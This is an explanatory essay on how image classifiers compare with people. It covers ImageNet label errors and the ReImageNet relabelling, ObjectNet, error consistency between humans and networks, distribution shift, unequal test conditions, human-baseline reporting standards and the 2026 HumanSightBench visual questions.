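| ReImageNet's finding | Images | Share | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
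|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valid label, and the original is right | 28,685 | 57.4% | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| One valid label, and the original is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% | 35.6% | 46.1% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| Several valid labels, but not the original | 1,387 | 2.8% | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| No valid label | 1,886 | 3.8% | – | – |

In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that only 0.3% of the labels were wrong. They used different images, 1,500 from the test set, but the organisers collected both sets in much the same way, so the difference in images probably explains little of the gap.

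The method of checking explains more, because Russakovsky and colleagues found the wrong labels while sorting the errors that Karpathy and GoogLeNet had made. Those errors covered 148 images. If 12% of the labels in the sample were wrong, there would be about 180 wrong labels, more than the check could have found even if all 148 images had been mislabelled. With five guesses, a labeller can often include both the wrong official label and the right one, and the image is then never checked.

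The standard for a correct label also changed. The 2026 annotators judged each image against revised definitions and put far more work into difficult cases. One photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks almost identical to the sidewinder, an American species. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The 2014 paper had named fine-grained classes, such as species of birds, as the main source of remaining label errors.

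The new figures are not final either. ReImageNet found multiple valid labels in 33.3% of images, while earlier relabelling projects found them in 11% to 22%. The result depends on how small an object has to be before annotators ignore it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* left 3,163 images, or 6.3%, without any label. The ReImageNet annotators are not wildlife experts, and they are still checking their work.

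### Scores on the new labels

EVA-02 scores 91.3% on the original labels and 91.4% on ReImageNet's labels, which exclude images with no valid class. GPT-5.4 rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. Two open-weight general models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, score 77.0% and 74.9% on ReImageNet's labels. EVA-02's overall lead comes from images whose original label is correct. GPT-5.4 does about 10 points better where the original label is wrong, probably because EVA-02 trained on ImageNet's labels and learned some of their mistakes.

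The gap between the two kinds of model also depends on how researchers ask the question. GPT-5.4 named each object in its own words without seeing the list of classes, and software matched its answer to the nearest class name. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tried both methods with the older GPT-4o on 625 relabelled classes. It scored 77.6% without the list and 82.4% with it, compared with 90.0% for EVA-02. A general model, like an untrained human labeller, can lose points when it doesn't know which classes are available, though Qwen3-VL did slightly better without the list.

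Kisel and colleagues also had their trained annotators review images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. The annotators saw GPT-4o's answer next to others, without knowing the source, and adopted it or added it to their own in about half of the disputed single-label cases. Human judgement is therefore no longer a fully independent standard for grading these models. The ReImageNet researchers did not test people on the task, so there is no matching human score for EVA-02's 91.4%. Labeller E's 97.4% comes from different labels and a sample of 1,000 images, so comparing the two scores cannot show whether the person or the model is more accurate.

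## Whether a better ImageNet score means better vision

A program can make fewer errors than people on ImageNet without seeing better than people, because ImageNet tests one collection of photographs with one list of classes and one scoring rule. A claim of better vision implies that the advantage carries over to other pictures and other visual tasks. In 2015, Microsoft's researchers claimed only that their network made fewer errors than people on ImageNet. By 2022, the best networks had caught up with the best trained labeller on that test. But ImageNetV2 had already proved harder for networks than for trained people, even though its photographs were also ordinary pictures that people had chosen to post on Flickr.

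### Household objects in unusual positions

Photographs on the web mostly show objects upright and in their usual surroundings, so a network can rely partly on the surroundings. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites experiments in which networks could still predict an object's class after researchers removed the object from the picture.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet, a test set without these regularities. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app specified which of four rooms to use, how to rotate the object, and whether to photograph it from above, the side or at 45 degrees. The app showed the desired pose with a drawing of a box, because an example picture might have steered workers towards typical specimens. The researchers collected 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000,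 covering 313 kinds of object. Most objects were centred and in plain view, which made the test easier than ImageNet in that respect.

ImageNet has classes for 113 of the 313 kinds. Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these 113 than on ImageNet's photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152, the design behind the 2015 contest winner, got 29% right with its first guess. Newer networks did better on both test sets, but the gap between the two did not close. In a preliminary check, seven people reached about 95%. But they were answering an easier question, which objects were present in the scene, so the difference between 29% and 95% exaggerates the human lead.

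Barbu and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for background and viewpoint. These figures overstate the effects, because the researchers ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room, so chance alone would create a gap of 10 points or more between the best and worst of the four rooms. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points does not depend on this calculation.

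Unfamiliarity with the style of the photographs explains only part of the drop. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and using 64 pictures per class raised it to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points.

Ali Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that the networks had to classify whole, often cluttered scenes, although their task was to recognise a single object. When he gave them the object in isolation, the drop was substantially smaller, so part of the difficulty lay in picking out the object rather than recognising it. That is still a limitation of the networks' vision, since people can recognise objects in uncropped pictures. Some of the drop may have nothing to do with vision, because *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports that ImageNet's annotation problems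 carry over to ObjectNet and other test sets derived from it.

ImageNet itself hardly exposes this reliance on surroundings. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues attributed 13.8% of ViT-3B's remaining mistakes to spurious correlations. These mistakes affected only about 52 of 20,000 images. In one case, the network predicted "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer.

### Equal scores and different mistakes

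Two labellers can have the same score but fail on entirely different images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposes a measure called error consistency, which shows how much more often two labellers fail on the same images than they would by chance.

Suppose that two labellers each get 90 of 100 images right. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 81 images and both wrong on 1, so their results match on 82%. Now suppose that they share five of their ten errors. Both are then right on 85 images and wrong on 5, so their results match on 90%. Error consistency, written κ, is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

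κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44

It is 1 if the two make all their errors on the same images and 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts.

The published counts from 2014 give a κ of 0.30 for Karpathy and GoogLeNet, and 0.23 for Karpathy and his colleague A2. The second figure comes from only 204 images and has a standard error of about 0.14, so the two κ values are statistically indistinguishable. Wrong official labels also inflate both values, because they make both members of each pair fail on the same images.

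Too few errors are made on ordinary photographs for a precise comparison, so Geirhos and colleagues mainly used altered images. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, such as chair, dog and car. The largest set had 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and various networks trained on ImageNet classified them.

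| Pair compared on the shape-and-texture images | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's designers modelled it on the primate visual system, but its errors were much closer to those of an ordinary network than to those of people. Across 16 standard networks, higher ImageNet accuracy did not go with more human-like errors on these images or on line drawings, but it did on silhouettes. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the more accurate networks were slightly less consistent with people, though only two people took that test.

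A system could make different mistakes from people and still see better than they do. But the low consistency makes it harder to infer from a test score how a system will perform in other situations. People tend to find the same images hard, so one person's score is a reasonable guide to where another will succeed. A network with the same score may fail on images that nobody would expect to be hard.

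Pooling answers, as the ensembles of 2015 did, helps most when the members' errors are independent. Because the networks are similar to one another, six trained on the same photographs may gain less from pooling than six independent judges would.

### Networks trained on far more images

The networks in these comparisons were trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) added networks trained on up to 940 million images. The researchers tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, blurred and noisy photographs, rotated pictures and false colours. These are cases of distribution shift, in which the test images differ from those a model was trained on.

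| Network | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

ViT-L was more accurate on average than the people, and Noisy Student beat them by a large margin. The best networks led on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture.

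More training data narrowed the gap between networks and people much more in accuracy than in error consistency. Noisy Student was the most accurate network, but its errors resembled people's less than ResNet-50's did. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, had the most human-like errors, but its consistency with people was still well below that between two people. More accurate networks also made more human-like errors on the five sets where people led, but there was no such pattern on the other 12.

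Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks resemble one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training images. On line drawings, two different designs trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, had a κ of 0.68, while two copies of ResNet-50 had a κ of only 0.10 when one had trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. On silhouettes, however, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67, so shared training images are probably only part of the explanation.

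These results are strong evidence that networks can match people on distorted images, but weaker evidence of how well people can do. The 200-millisecond limit kept the comparison close to a single pass through a network, and the researchers note that people might do better with more time. Some of the networks had also probably seen many greyscale or low-contrast pictures in their huge training sets, so not every alteration was new to them.

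### Unequal test conditions

The time limit is one example of a general problem that Firestone (2020) describes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, using a distinction from linguistics and child psychology. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Other differences remain even after researchers remove such obstacles. A chimpanzee cannot pronounce English, so one research team taught a chimpanzee sign language instead, but it still failed to learn the grammar.

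Some odd behaviour by networks has similarly superficial causes. One network classified a pattern of grey bars as a crossword puzzle, which seems less absurd given that it had to choose an ImageNet class. When Zhou and Firestone restricted people's choices in a similar way, people picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes another case, a 2016 experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred pictures to the limit of human recognition. One small further reduction lowered human accuracy by 71 percentage points on average, but machine accuracy by only 14. The researchers concluded that people use visual features that the machines lacked. But they had chosen the crops based on the limit for humans. Firestone reports that when crops were chosen at a network's own limit, its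 accuracy fell just as sharply.

People and networks still differed in judging whether two shapes are the same, and that difference held up under this kind of scrutiny. People learned one such task from six examples, while the best network tested was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone accepts this as a real limitation of those networks, which were of a type common in the late 2010s, because the shapes were simple and both people and networks chose between the same two answers.

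Unequal conditions can also make a system look better than it is. A network that recognises a boat by the water around it performs well without being able to recognise boats. Comparisons can overrate people too, and in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability.

As a test of vision, the 1,000-class task put people at a disadvantage. Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories in 2021 because most people can easily tell a dog from a cat or a chair but don't know the names of a hundred dog breeds. Karpathy made 18 errors because he didn't realize the right class was an option. These errors clearly understate his ability to recognize objects, since the right class was usually obvious once someone pointed it out. Without them he would have made 58 errors, or 3.9%, and no program would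 have had a lower error rate until ResNet in December 2015.

Karpathy's 28 errors on similar classes are harder to excuse, because someone who cannot tell two terriers apart lacks a relevant ability, even if only because they never learned it. But he had far fewer example images than GoogLeNet, so we can't infer much from these errors about how well a person could learn the distinction. He did have the advantage of time to reason about what an image showed.

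### What a human baseline should report

Researchers have since begun to set standards for measuring human performance in such comparisons. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that rigorous comparisons on the same task help support accurate claims about algorithms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes a list of items that applies equally well to tests with photographs. The table applies this list to the 2014 experiment, drawing on both the ImageNet paper and Karpathy's blog post.

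| Item to report | Met in 2014? |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Yes: two |
| Their qualifications | Partly: practice on ImageNet, but no measure of how well they knew animals |
| How the researchers recruited them | Yes for Karpathy, who describes the failed attempts to use others; little about A2 |
| Performance statistics | Yes: error rates, paired counts and a significance test |
| Differences between the human and machine tests | Mostly: same images and scoring, with the human's 13 examples per class described |
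| Test conditions and resources | Yes: the labelling page and the time per image |

The experiment does well on this list. Its main weakness was its design, because two colleagues are not a representative sample of people. Full reporting lets a reader see that problem but does not correct it.

### Visual tests in 2026

Many current tests ask general models, which handle both text and images, open-ended questions about pictures. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published on 13 November, contains 2,876 such questions. The tasks include counting objects, following a line through crossings and reading text. The researchers kept a question only if three ordinary people independently answered it correctly, and they excluded questions that required specialist knowledge or that a model could answer without the picture.

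Eight models each had three attempts at every question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the questions on telling similar things apart but 27.5% of those on counting. That was still the best counting result of the eight. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, solved 10.7% of the counting questions.

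The corresponding human score is 100%, but only because the researchers discarded every question that any of the three people got wrong. They also removed questions that models had already mastered. Both filters widen the gap, so the 34 points between GPT-6 Astra and a perfect score do not measure how far models trail people on visual tasks in general. The result does show that people reliably answer many simple visual questions that the best of these models could not answer in three attempts.

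ImageNet's choice of classes, which includes many dog breeds, had the opposite effect. Models now often correct people on ImageNet's photographs, though the trained annotators judged GPT-4o wrong in about half of their disagreements with it. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* concludes that people and models together label images better than either alone, and its annotators now see general models' answers when they recheck their work.
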